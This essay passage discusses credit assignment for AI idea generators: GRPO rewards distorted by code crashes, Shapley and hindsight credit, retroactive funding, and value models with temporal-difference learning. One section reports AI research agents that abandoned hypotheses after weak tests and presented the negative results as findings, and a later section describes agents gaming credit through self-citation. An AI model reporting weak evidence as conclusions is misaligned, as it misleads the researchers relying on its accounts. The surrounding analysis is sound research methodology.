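The pre-training reward, 1/loss, makes the problem worse. The starting program had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that changes nothing earns 1/3.255 = 0.307. The best idea from the search reached a loss of 3.141, which earns 0.318, only 0.011 more. A crash lowers the reward by 0.307, about 27 times that gain.

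GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 80% of a group run but do no better than the starting program, and the rest crash. The average reward is 0.246 and the standard deviation is 0.123. An idea that runs without improving on the starting program then has an advantage of +0.50, an idea as good as the best from the search has +0.59, and a crash has −2.0. Training on these advantages teaches a generator to avoid crashes but almost nothing about which ideas are good.

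Si and colleagues describe the rise in average reward on this task, from 0.194 to 0.246, as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. But they calculate each loss as 1 divided by the average reward, which counts crashed programs as zero, so the loss would also fall if fewer programs crashed.

Many of the crashes depend more on the executor, the model that writes the code, than on the idea. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. At least 42 of every 100 ideas therefore failed with GPT-5 but ran with Claude, which is at least 72% of GPT-5's failures. With an average score of 0.45 for ideas that run, the same set of ideas would average about 0.38 with Claude as executor and 0.19 with GPT-5.

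Penalising ideas that the executor can't implement makes sense if developers will only ever use that executor. But coding models improve quickly, and a generator trained to avoid ideas that GPT-5 couldn't implement would keep avoiding them even when a later model could.

### Treating a crash as missing data

One remedy is to treat a crash like an inconclusive test and leave the generator's weights unchanged. The table compares this with scoring failures as zero, using invented scores for two ideas and the two success rates above. The last column shows another remedy, described below.

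| Idea | Score if it runs | Chance of running | Failures count as 0 | Failures count as missing | Extra weight on high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.48 | 84% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Ambitious | 0.60 | 42% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Scoring failures as zero favors the simple idea, although the ambitious one is better whenever someone manages to implement it.

Developers also have to leave crashes out of the baseline. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes a related method for AI agents that search for information. If an agent runs out of space or turns before it answers, that attempt causes no update of its own but still counts towards the group's average. If the average for research ideas included crashes as zeros, every idea that ran would still look good, however useless it was.

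Some runs crash because the idea itself is incoherent or needs more memory than any available machine has. As with inconclusive tests, developers would still need a small penalty for kinds of ideas that keep wasting runs.

*RLPF* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives failures different scores. A model that writes programs receives −0.05 if it produces no program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. These scores make sense for training an executor, which needs to learn how to get closer to working code, but they would give an idea generator another reward for ideas that are easy to implement.

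### Using more or better implementers

Developers could also send an idea to a second implementer before recording a failure. If each implementer had an independent 42% chance of success, three would get 80% of ideas to run. The gain would be smaller in practice because some ideas tend to fail with every implementer. Most errors in the automatic executor came from complicated changes or from software that it couldn't install. Still, Claude ran many of the ideas that GPT-5 failed to run, which suggests that a second attempt by a different model would often be worthwhile. Trying again only after a crash would require far fewer runs than running every idea several times.

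Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, instead paired a small model that generates ideas with a much stronger model that carries them out. They trained only the generator, partly because a promising strategy can receive poor feedback when its implementation fails. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, the pair scored 91.89 out of 100, against 89.10 for the best human solution. With GPT-OSS-120B as a weaker executor, the score was 83.19, close to the 83.72 from training GPT-OSS-120B to do both jobs. Training only the small generator cost about 58% less.

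The stronger executor evidently helped a lot, but it wasn't enough alone. Two other search systems that used it without a trained generator scored 78.36 and 83.80. Separating idea generation from execution doesn't by itself solve the credit problem. Si and colleagues also trained only the generator, and the executor's mistakes still lowered its reward.

### Rewarding the best result

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average, while a scientist may care more about one excellent result than about a hundred decent ones. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that maximising the average can make a generator settle on safe choices. They replaced the average with

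V = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over possible outcomes and β controls how much extra weight high rewards receive. When β is close to zero, V is close to the ordinary average. As β grows, V approaches the highest possible reward. The last column of the table above uses β = 10, which is enough to put the ambitious idea ahead even though its failures still count as zero.

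Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined this with an archive of earlier solutions. The system chooses which one to develop next based on the best result each has led to, plus a bonus for solutions that rank highly. The bonus shrinks each time the system returns to the same solution. A rare success therefore remains available even if the generator stops producing similar ones. With 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, the method beat the best earlier results on almost all the problems they tried. For example, it produced a program that ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of graphics chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human version.

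They trained a separate copy of the model on each problem and cared only about the best solution it found, so their results don't show that the trained model would produce better ideas about a new problem. *CURIO* (2026) also warns that putting too much weight on high rewards may reduce exploration of promising directions that currently score poorly.

The method also works better with accurate measurements, such as a program's running time, than with noisy ones. If 100 equally good ideas receive scores with random errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. A generator rewarded for the best of a group would then learn mostly from luck. Developers could reduce this problem by retesting the best ideas before rewarding them.

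Keeping an archive helps only if results arrive in time to influence the next round. That is easy when a test takes 25 minutes, but in the protein example, ten rounds of search could take a century.

### Repetition without crashes

Crashes can't be the only reason that generators become repetitive. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to propose software improvements, using a value model as the reward. The value model had learned from the results of past changes, so no new program had to run during training. The generator still concentrated on a few families of methods, and more accurate value models made this worse. As the value model's accuracy at choosing the better of two changes rose from 55% to 67% to 83%, the most common family's share of the ideas rose from 49% to 59% to 63%.

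This seems to happen because a family with slightly better rewards becomes more common, receives more updates and becomes more common still. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) examines a similar loss of variety in research loops where real runs provide the score.

Zou and colleagues found that the wording of the ideas stayed about as varied while the methods became much more alike. That may explain why Si and colleagues didn't clearly improve their results by penalising ideas that shared words with earlier ones, although the penalty kept the wording varied. They also tried two other fixes, a bonus for longer reasoning and showing the generator earlier results. They stopped these trials early, so the evidence against all three fixes is weak.

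*REI* sorts ideas into families by method and lowers the rewards of families that usually score well, exempting the best idea from each family in a group. On a benchmark built from public records of small-model training, the largest family's share was 62% after ordinary GRPO and 34% with this correction.

The correction helped less when a coding agent implemented the ideas for a company's recommendation system. The generator's top idea improved the system in 69% of cases with the correction and 68% without it. At least one of its top three ideas improved the system in 83% of cases with the correction and 79% without it. The correction could also do harm, since some families of methods may score well because they really are better.

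### When the program runs but the test is weak

An executor can also fail without crashing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

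They did all the research engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own first approaches. The bigger problem was that the agents abandoned good hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, a grader called it "a huge leap" to claim from a few failed signals that none could work. The agents identified many of the same weaknesses in their own reviews, but they usually responded by adding caveats.

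Training on these negative results would have penalised the hypotheses for the weakness of the tests. As with the protein trial, a failure is weak evidence against an idea when the test was unlikely to detect a real effect. Treating crashes as missing data wouldn't help, because the programs ran correctly. The developers would need to record each test's chance of detecting a real effect and make the update smaller when that chance was low.

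Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had spent months developing their own answers. But the faults they described were basic, and a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex software, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

### Learning from experiments already done

Developers can avoid both the wait and any mistakes the executor would add by rewarding a generator for matching recorded results. *SynReason* does this for chemistry by training a language model to rank sets of starting ingredients for making an inorganic material of a given composition. The reward depends on how well the model's answers match syntheses that chemists have already carried out. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way predicted recorded recipes better than models without this training that were up to eight times as large.

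Despite its name, "Reinforcement Learning Experimental Feedback" took its feedback from existing records and involved no new experiments. The reward for a new recipe can therefore be wrong. For example, chemists can make lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, from either lithium carbonate or lithium hydroxide. If the records contained only the carbonate recipe, the model would lose reward for suggesting the hydroxide recipe, even though it works.

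*REI* provides better evidence that lessons from old results can carry over to new tests, because Zou and colleagues trained their generator on recorded outcomes and then ran its new ideas. Even without the correction for repetition, the generator's top idea improved the company's recommendation system in 68% of cases, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. The generator had an advantage over a general-purpose model because it had learned from the history of the kind of system it was asked to improve. It could also check its ideas quickly. A biologist's records are much less complete and contain few results for the unfamiliar proteins where a new idea would be most valuable.

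## How can an idea earn credit for later discoveries?

An idea's own test can miss most of its value. In the protein example, the trial failed but produced a measurement that made a later discovery possible. To reward an idea like that, developers have to trace the discovery back to earlier work and decide how much credit each piece of that work deserves.

### Value that arrives through other people's work

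Scientists can take decades to find a use for a result. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined the citation histories of more than 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year, then scored it by how far its yearly counts fell below that line. The highest scores went to papers that were hardly cited for a long time and then peaked suddenly. One was a 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide. Its citations took off around 2007, when researchers wanted a cheap way to make graphene.

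Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between papers with delayed recognition and ordinary ones, because delays of every length occur. Many of the papers with the most extreme delays became important in a field other than their own. A review date based on the usual wait in the idea's own field would therefore often be too early.

*The dual frontier* (Ahmadpour and Jones, 2017) measured how far research is from practical inventions, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million articles. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, and a paper cited by that paper is two steps away. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four steps long. A citation doesn't prove that an inventor needed the earlier work, but a reward that reached only one step back would miss many possible contributions.

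A false idea can also lead to a discovery. Early in 1896, soon after the discovery of X-rays, Henri Poincaré suggested that materials that glow after exposure to light might also give off X-rays. Henri Becquerel tested this by placing uranium salts on photographic plates wrapped in black paper and leaving them in the sun. The plates darkened, which seemed to confirm the idea. When cloudy weather interrupted the work, he put the salts and plates in a drawer. He later developed the plates anyway and found strong images. The uranium had needed no sunlight, and its radiation had nothing to do with glowing. Becquerel had discovered radioactivity. Marie and Pierre Curie followed up his work and discovered radium two years later.

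A reward for truth would give Poincaré's suggestion no credit, but the suggestion was valuable because it led someone to put uranium next to a photographic plate. That involved a lot of luck, so a generator shouldn't learn much from this one case. Over many cases, though, credit for later discoveries could help it learn which kinds of test tend to turn up something useful even when the hypothesis is wrong.

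### Credit that shrinks with each step

The simplest rule gives each idea a fixed fraction of the credit that its successor receives. If that fraction is 0.5 and the discovery of radium is worth 1, Becquerel's experiment earns 0.5 and Poincaré's suggestion earns 0.25. A paper two to four steps from a patent would earn between 0.25 and about 0.06 of the patent's value.

Unlike discounting by years, this rule doesn't reduce an idea's credit for the time it goes unread, so the graphite oxide paper would lose nothing for its half-century wait. But the number of steps depends on how people divide up their work. If Becquerel had published his experiment as two papers, one building on the other, Poincaré's credit would have fallen to 0.125 even though his contribution was the same.

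The rule also has to handle ideas that build on several earlier ones. Suppose every paper cites 30 others. If each cited paper receives 0.5 of the citing paper's credit, a discovery worth 1 produces 15 units of credit at the first step and 225 at the second. Splitting the 0.5 equally among the cited papers prevents this growth, but each then receives 1/60, whether it was essential or cited only out of politeness.

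### Dividing credit by contribution

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit according to what each contribution adds. An idea's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total value when it joins the ideas that came before it, averaged over every order in which the ideas could arrive.

Suppose a discovery worth 1 needs idea A and either B or C. In the protein example, A could be the new measurement, while B and C are two collections of patient samples, either of which would do. There are six possible orders:

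| Order of arrival | What completes the discovery |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the discovery in four of the six possible orders, so it earns 2/3 of the credit, while B and C earn 1/6 each. The shares always add up to the value of the discovery, and an idea that never makes a difference earns nothing.

A more obvious method is to credit each idea with the value that would be lost without it. A then gets the full 1, while B and C get nothing because either can replace the other. If the discovery instead needed both A and B, removing either would prevent it, so each would get 1 and the total credit would be twice the discovery's value. The Shapley value would give them half each.

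The calculation requires the value of every combination of ideas, including combinations that never existed. Twenty ideas have more than a million combinations. Sampling some of the orders in which ideas could be added makes the arithmetic manageable but doesn't supply the missing values. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that methods based on Shapley values could help to price scientific data used to train models, if feedback is fast and the calculation is practical. Engineers can retrain a model without one block of data and measure what changes, but nobody can rerun the history of a disease without the new measurement.

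Duplicate ideas can also distort the shares. If three interchangeable ideas could each combine with idea A to complete a discovery, A earns 3/4 of the credit and the others earn 1/12 each. If the owner of one of the three then registers a trivial variant, there are four interchangeable ideas worth 1/20 each, and the owner's total rises from 1/12 to 1/10. Developers would have to merge duplicates before dividing the credit.

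### Credit by explanation

Another approach starts from the outcome and looks for what made it more likely, however long ago that happened. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) compares the probability of a choice before the outcome is known with its probability given the outcome. Suppose a generator proposes a new measurement in 10% of its projects on a disease, but 40% of the projects that led to a treatment included one. By Bayes' theorem, projects with a new measurement were four times as likely as the average project to lead to a treatment. If only 10% of the projects that led to a treatment had included one, proposing a measurement would earn no credit.

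This comparison needs many histories that ended in similar outcomes, but the most important discoveries happen only once. It can also mislead when something else influences both the choice and the outcome. For example, if well-funded laboratories are more likely both to develop measurements and to find treatments, the measurements will get credit for the effect of funding.

A language model can try to explain a single sequence of events instead. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the record of a finished game and asked which earlier events explained the result. Their procedure moves the reward to those events in proportion to the weights the model gives them. They can then ask the model what explains each of those events, and move the reward further back. The total reward stays the same throughout.

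One example comes from Crafter, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. A player finished with a reward of 4.00, made up of 0.5 for collecting wood, 1.5 for making a wooden sword and 2.0 for collecting stone. The first round of explanation assigned the 4.00 to those three achievements. The second round moved credit to the steps that had made them possible, including placing a table and making a pickaxe, which would otherwise have earned nothing. Collecting wood ended up with the most credit, about 1.6 to 1.8 across three such games, because several later steps depended on it.

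In the protein example, the explanation might give the new measurement a weight of 0.6 and a study of patient tissue a weight of 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If the protein idea explains why the laboratory invented the measurement, the second round moves the measurement's entire 0.75 to the protein idea, because in the procedure Corcoll and colleagues define, an event with an explanation of its own passes on all the credit it receives. For science, it would make more sense for each link to keep part of its share, because otherwise all the credit would go to the oldest ideas in the lineage.

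The method worked well in the games used to test it. When the only reward in Crafter came at the end of games lasting up to 1,000 steps, agents trained with it earned about twice as much reward as those trained with LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit. But those training runs used only one round of explanation, so they don't test whether passing credit further back helps. Assigning credit was also easier for the language model in Crafter than it would be in science, because its training data probably included the fact that a pickaxe helps to collect stone. If asked about special relativity, the model might give most of the credit to the Michelson–Morley experiment, as many textbooks do, although historians disagree about how much that experiment influenced Einstein.

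### Judging an ancestor by its descendants

AI search avoids some of this uncertainty because the system creates each new program from a known earlier one and can test it quickly. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) used the resulting family trees to improve coding agents that rewrite their own software. They found that an agent's own test score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be, so their system pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants when deciding which agent to modify next.

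In a made-up example, agent X solves 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 7 of 30, while agent Y solves 3 of 10 and its descendants solve 24 of 40. X leads 50% to 30% on the agents' own scores, but Y leads 54% to 30% when each agent's results are pooled with its descendants' results.

On a set of 60 software-repair tasks, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7%. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that relies mainly on each agent's own score, solved 53.3%. The difference is only two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time, 517 hours against 1,231.

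Lai, Lai and Liu (2026), in *Beyond the Node*, adapted the method to a search for heuristics, which are programs that find good but not necessarily perfect solutions to problems such as planning a short route through many cities. They objected to counting all descendants equally because a language model changes the program in every generation, so a distant descendant may share very little with its ancestor. They multiplied each descendant's weight by 0.8 for every generation separating it from the ancestor.

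Suppose a program scores 0.3 out of 1, its child 0.6 and its grandchild 0.9. Their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The weighted average is

(1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) ≈ 0.56

which is much better than the program's own 0.3. Lai and colleagues also add a small amount of neutral evidence to each estimate, so that one lucky score can't dominate it.

The paper's pseudocode doesn't quite match this formula. It adds each new score in full to every ancestor, then applies the decay to those totals. Implemented as written, this would count a distant descendant several times and give it more weight than a close one. The published code may handle this differently, so it's worth checking before copying the method.

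Given 1,000 evaluations, the system's programs produced routes through 100 cities that were on average 9.2% longer than the shortest possible, compared with 11.8% for an earlier tree search. With 50 cities, the size used during the search, the earlier method did slightly better (9.7% against 10.4%). Removing the decay made the 50-city routes about 5% longer but made almost no difference on a packing problem. These are averages of three runs, so they are modest evidence for the decay and very little for the exact value of 0.8, which Lai and colleagues chose after comparing it only with 0 and 0.5.

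Both systems use an idea's descendants to decide where to search next, but not to train the model that writes the programs. Developers who used descendants for training would have to account for how much attention each idea receives, because a famous laboratory's idea may have more successful descendants simply because more people work on it. Averaging the descendants' scores, as both systems do, helps reduce this bias, whereas adding up their successes would make it worse.

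### DiscoveryRSI and recorded contributions

Outside such searches, someone has to record where each idea came from. DiscoveryRSI, released by Zhong and colleagues in October 2026, does this for teams of AI agents. One agent coordinates the work, while others propose or revise hypotheses. Each version of a hypothesis becomes a node in a research tree, linked to the version or versions it came from. The system also keeps the drafts, data, analyses and decisions behind each version.

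After model critics have compared the hypotheses, the system divides the credit in four steps:

- **Weight.** A hypothesis that passes the system's checks receives a weight between 0.5 and 2. The weight depends on how well it did in the comparisons, how certain its rating is, and whether it made progress on its predecessor.
- **Shares.** Coordinators receive 20% of the weight. The remaining 80% goes in equal parts to the agents' runs that produced the hypothesis or supplied supporting work, according to the records.
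- **Missing records.** If the records don't show who did the work, that share stays unassigned. An agent earns nothing just for taking part or for having written an ancestor of the hypothesis.
- **Caps.** A family of related hypotheses can hand out at most 2 units of credit, and no single run can receive more than 2.

If a hypothesis with a weight of 1.5 had one coordinator, one proposer and one reviser, the coordinator would receive 0.3 and the other two 0.6 each. If the records of the proposer and reviser were missing, the coordinator would still receive 0.3 and the other 1.2 would stay unassigned. If the agents registered five versions of the same hypothesis, each with a weight of 1, the family cap would cut each version's weight to 0.4, and registering more versions would gain them nothing once the family had reached its cap.

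Leaving credit unassigned seems sensible, because giving it to whoever kept records would reward them for other agents' work. The rule still favors well-documented contributions, and the 20% for coordination is a convention. Zhong and colleagues say the shares are not estimates of what would have happened without each contributor.

The bigger limitation is that DiscoveryRSI bases credit on the critics' assessments rather than on whether the hypotheses are true. If the critics rate a mistaken idea highly, good records will only help the system reward the agents that developed it. DiscoveryRSI could use the same records to assign credit based on validated results, but it has not yet done so.

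The figures for improvement also come from the developers. After two rounds of improvement, the average quality score given by GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 4.86 to 5.39 out of 10. The hypotheses became much easier to test, but their scores for importance and novelty fell. Between rounds, the system could change its working methods as well as the model's weights. Zhong and colleagues also report no comparison with a simpler rule, such as equal credit for every contributor, so it is unclear how much the credit rule helped.

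The researchers also looked for later papers with a measurement, experimental design or other content that could help develop or test each hypothesis. Another model judged that 6.3% of DiscoveryRSI's hypotheses had such a match, against 2.3% for Claude Opus 5. But an automatic search first had to find a candidate paper, and it found one much less often for Claude's proposals, partly because of how they were formatted. Among proposals with a candidate paper, the match rates were almost equal, at 20.8% and 20.0%. A match doesn't show that the hypothesis was right or that anyone had read it.

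### Paying for ideas after they succeed

DiscoveryRSI's developers control all its agents. When different organisations own the agents, credit also has to cross institutional boundaries, and Tomašev and colleagues propose using money to transfer it. Under retroactive funding, a funder rewards work after its value has become clear. The reasoning is that people can agree more easily on what has been valuable than on what will be.

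A laboratory can't pay for experiments with money it might receive in twenty years. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest impact certificates, which entitle their holders to a share of any future reward. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of earning $1 million. A certificate for a tenth of the reward has an expected value of $5,000, before allowing for risk and delay. The laboratory can sell it today, and the buyer then waits for any reward. Tomašev and colleagues see certificates as an addition to ordinary grants, since early sales may not cover expensive tests.

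One proposal for deciding who should be paid is to have AI agents log every earlier hypothesis they retrieve or build on. The logs would form a dependency graph. An algorithm such as PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, could then find the ideas that the most important later work depends on. If an idea with a score of 1 depends equally on two others, it passes half of its score to each, leaving aside a small adjustment that PageRank makes. Those two then divide what they receive among the ideas they depend on.

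One serious objection, which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody has an objective way to measure an idea's impact. Citation counts miss much of what research does for society. A dependency graph can show that a treatment used an earlier measurement, but someone still has to decide what the treatment is worth compared with a theorem.

Retroactive rewards could also encourage generators to register large numbers of speculative claims. If registering an idea costs nothing and each has a one in 10,000 chance of earning $50,000, every claim has an expected value of $5. A million claims would have an expected value of $5 million, even if their owner never intended to test any of them. A refundable deposit would discourage this but favor organizations that can afford to leave money tied up. Tomašev and colleagues note the same problem with the deposits they propose for negative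 results. Paying only for ideas that someone demonstrably used would be better.

Proof of use is vulnerable to self-citation. An agent could cite its own earlier ideas whenever it writes a new one, or a company could run thousands of agents that cite each other. Even an accurate log of what an agent retrieved may overstate dependence, because the agent can retrieve a hundred papers and use only two. Ignoring links within one organisation would remove the simplest abuse, along with some real contributions. Credit could also start only from validated results, so that agents that only cite each other would earn nothing without one. If a result later failed to replicate, the same graph could be used to trace which credit to take back.

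Paying the owner of a generator doesn't train the generator. Developers would still have to convert the payment into a reward for particular proposals, often long after replacing the model that made them.

### Would someone else have had the idea?

All these methods can give an idea too much credit if someone else was about to have it. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. He thought many apparently solitary discoveries would have been made by several people if rivals hadn't stopped working once they saw the result in print.

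Radioactivity, for example, would probably have been discovered soon even without Becquerel. Silvanus Thompson, working in London, found at almost the same time as Becquerel that uranium salts darkened a covered photographic plate.

An idea that others would have had two years later earns credit only for those two years. Suppose a discovery produces benefits worth 1 a year for the next 20 years. Its total value is 20, but the discoverer added only 2. If there is an 80% chance that others would have made the discovery two years later and a 20% chance that nobody would have made it within the 20 years, the expected credit is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. Most of that credit, 4, comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would have made the discovery in that time.

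An idea that only made a later discovery possible can earn even less credit. Suppose another laboratory would have invented the protein measurement two years later. The group that used it six years after the original invention would still have had it in time, so the original invention might not have made the discovery happen any sooner.

Merton's count doesn't show that every discovery was about to happen anyway. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that the twelve people he identified as pioneers of energy conservation were not all saying the same thing. Two ideas can look identical in hindsight even though only one would have led to the next discovery.

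Crediting an idea by how much it sped up a discovery can also give absurd results for AI systems. If two copies of a generator propose the same idea on the same day, removing either copy causes no delay, so neither earns credit, even if no human would have had the idea for decades. Developers should therefore estimate the delay from removing the whole generator, then divide the credit between its copies.

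Acceleration matters as a reward when developers want to teach a generator which ideas to test with scarce laboratory time, because testing an idea that others will soon test anyway adds little. It is irrelevant to teaching the generator which ideas are right, since an idea's truth doesn't depend on how many other people had it.

To estimate acceleration, developers would need records that scientists rarely keep:

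- **Dated proposals.** These should include ideas that nobody published or tested, since a rival may have had the same idea and set it aside.
- **What people used.** Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had reported decades before Becquerel that uranium salts could affect photographic materials in the dark. Becquerel's father mentioned the work in a book in 1868, but it is hard to establish now whether it influenced his son.
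- **Rival projects.** Grant applications, laboratory notes and patent filings could show who was close to the same result, and who gave up after someone else published.
- **Other requirements.** The dates when instruments, samples and money became available would show what the discovery was actually waiting for.

Even with these records, the estimate would depend on judgement. Developers could get more direct evidence by publishing a random half of a few hundred ideas and keeping the rest sealed for two years. Tomašev and colleagues propose registering a cryptographic fingerprint of each idea to prove when it existed, and the same technique would let developers date the sealed ideas without revealing them. If other scientists independently proposed 60% of the sealed ideas within the two years, the typical idea would be worth less than two years of acceleration. For the remaining 40%, which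 would include the ideas that were hardest to replace, developers would know only that the acceleration was more than two years. Withholding a promising treatment would be wrong, so the experiment suits questions where a two-year delay does little harm, such as how to speed up a program.

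## How can a value model stand in for a late result?

Most of the credit for a discovery arrives years after the proposal, however developers divide it. Until then, they can train the generator on a value model's estimates of how likely the idea is to succeed. These estimates can improve long before the final result, because tests in cells or animals provide evidence about the idea.

### The value of an idea

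The value of an idea is its expected final outcome given the evidence so far:

V(xₜ) = E[G | xₜ]

Here xₜ is everything known at milestone t, including the idea itself, and G is the return. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the value is the probability that the idea will eventually succeed.

Pignatelli and colleagues define value relative to a policy, because later outcomes depend on how the agent acts. Once an idea has been proposed, laboratories and funders take most of the actions. An idea that nobody would fund therefore has a value of zero, however good it is. Developers who care about an idea's merit should have the value model predict what would happen if a typical executor tested it.

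Suppose the protein idea passes every test, with these illustrative values:

| Milestone | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.05 | |
| Cells respond | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Animals improve | 0.40 | +0.25 |
| Trial succeeds | 1 | +0.60 |

The changes add up to 0.95, which is the outcome minus the value at proposal.

If the values are right, nobody can predict whether the next change will be up or down on average. The value now must equal the average of the values that could follow the next milestone, because both are averages over the same final outcomes. With a discount factor γ and a possible reward r along the way, this becomes

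V(xₜ) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γV(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ]

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the two sides for one actual idea:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

The protein example has no discounting and no reward before the trial, so the first two errors are the changes in value. At the trial, the reward of 1 arrives and no further value remains, so the error is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

If an idea that fails any test is dropped and has a value of 0, then a value of 0.05 before the cell test and 0.15 after passing it implies that one in three such ideas passes. The error is 0.10 for a pass and −0.05 for a failure, so the average error is 1/3 × 0.10 − 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.

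### The generator's share

The generator made one decision, before anyone ran a test. Its credit is the value at proposal minus the baseline, which is the average value of proposals about this disease. If the value at proposal is 0.05 and the baseline is 0.02, the generator's credit is 0.03.

The later steps reflect new information and other people's work. The cell result mostly reveals something that was already true of the protein. The step after the animal test may be partly due to a chemist who found an unusually good compound.

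If the values are accurate, leaving out the later steps doesn't change the generator's average update but removes a lot of noise. If the generator were trained on trial outcomes alone, the average advantage would still be 0.03, but with a standard deviation of 0.22. Reducing the standard error to half the advantage would then take more than 200 tested ideas.

The later steps still affect the generator through the value model. If ideas valued at 0.05 keep succeeding 10% of the time, retraining the value model will raise the credit for the next such idea.

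*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) uses similar accounting to train software agents on long tasks. After each step, the system predicts the probability of eventual success and credits the step with the change in that probability. These agents take every step themselves, so they can receive credit for all the changes, but an idea generator should receive credit only for the first.

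### Learning an estimate from a later estimate

A value model could learn what a proposal is worth by waiting for trials to finish and training on their outcomes, which is called Monte Carlo learning. Temporal-difference learning trains each estimate on the next one instead:

V(xₜ) ← V(xₜ) + α · δₜ

With a learning rate α of 0.1, a good cell result raises the estimate for proposals like this one from 0.05 to 0.06, and a bad one lowers it to 0.045. Developers can make this update as soon as the cell results are in. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

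Bootstrapping also reduces variance. In the example, the trial outcome has a variance of 0.0475. The value after the cell test is 0.15 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.005. Learning from this value instead of the trial outcome takes about a tenth as many ideas for the same precision.

The cost is bias. Suppose the model assigns 0.60 to ideas that have passed the animal test, when the correct figure is 0.40. Three in eight ideas that pass the cell test also pass the animal test, so the error spreads backwards:

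| Milestone | Correct value | Value with the error |
|---|---|---|
| After the animal test | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After the cell test | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Proposal | 0.05 | 0.075 |

Every earlier estimate is now 50% too high. Thousands more cell and animal tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because only trials can measure the value of passing the animal test.

An error that inflates the value of all ideas equally also inflates the baseline, so the ranking of ideas stays the same. Uneven errors are more harmful because they can change the ranking. Suppose that for a second protein, half of the ideas pass the cell test and half of those pass the animal test, but the animal test predicts patient results poorly and only 16% of the remaining ideas succeed in trials. The value at proposal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.04, slightly below the first idea's 0.05. If the model assigns 0.40 to any idea that passes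 the animal test, the second idea appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10, and training favors the worse idea.

Corrections can also be slow to reach earlier estimates. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that temporal-difference learning needs exponentially more updates to correct such a bias as the number of steps before the reward grows. This is a serious problem in a game with hundreds of moves, but an idea has only a few milestones, however many years lie between them. Developers can therefore retrain the estimates for the last milestone first and work backwards.

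Developers can also mix the two methods by training on a weighted sum of the later errors:

δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first change, 0.10, counts toward the update to the proposal's estimate. With λ = 1, the full 0.95 counts, as in Monte Carlo learning. With λ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.10 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.375. A higher λ reduces the bias from bad intermediate estimates but increases the noise and the delay.

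Value estimates are especially suspect when made far from the outcome, and an idea is farthest from its outcome when it is first proposed. Liu and colleagues restarted their agents' tasks from the same point with different next actions and recorded how each attempt ended. A standard value model ranked the actions little better than chance when the end of the task was far away.

Their remedy is to give less weight to unreliable predicted probabilities. The weight is the product of two scores that compare the predictions with always guessing the average success rate. If the predictions are right on average but remove only a fifth of the squared error, both scores are 0.2 and the weight is 0.04. The rule is cautious, and the agents could fall back on a conventional estimate of the return. For a new idea there may be no better estimate, so developers would have to make smaller updates or wait.

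### Interim rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

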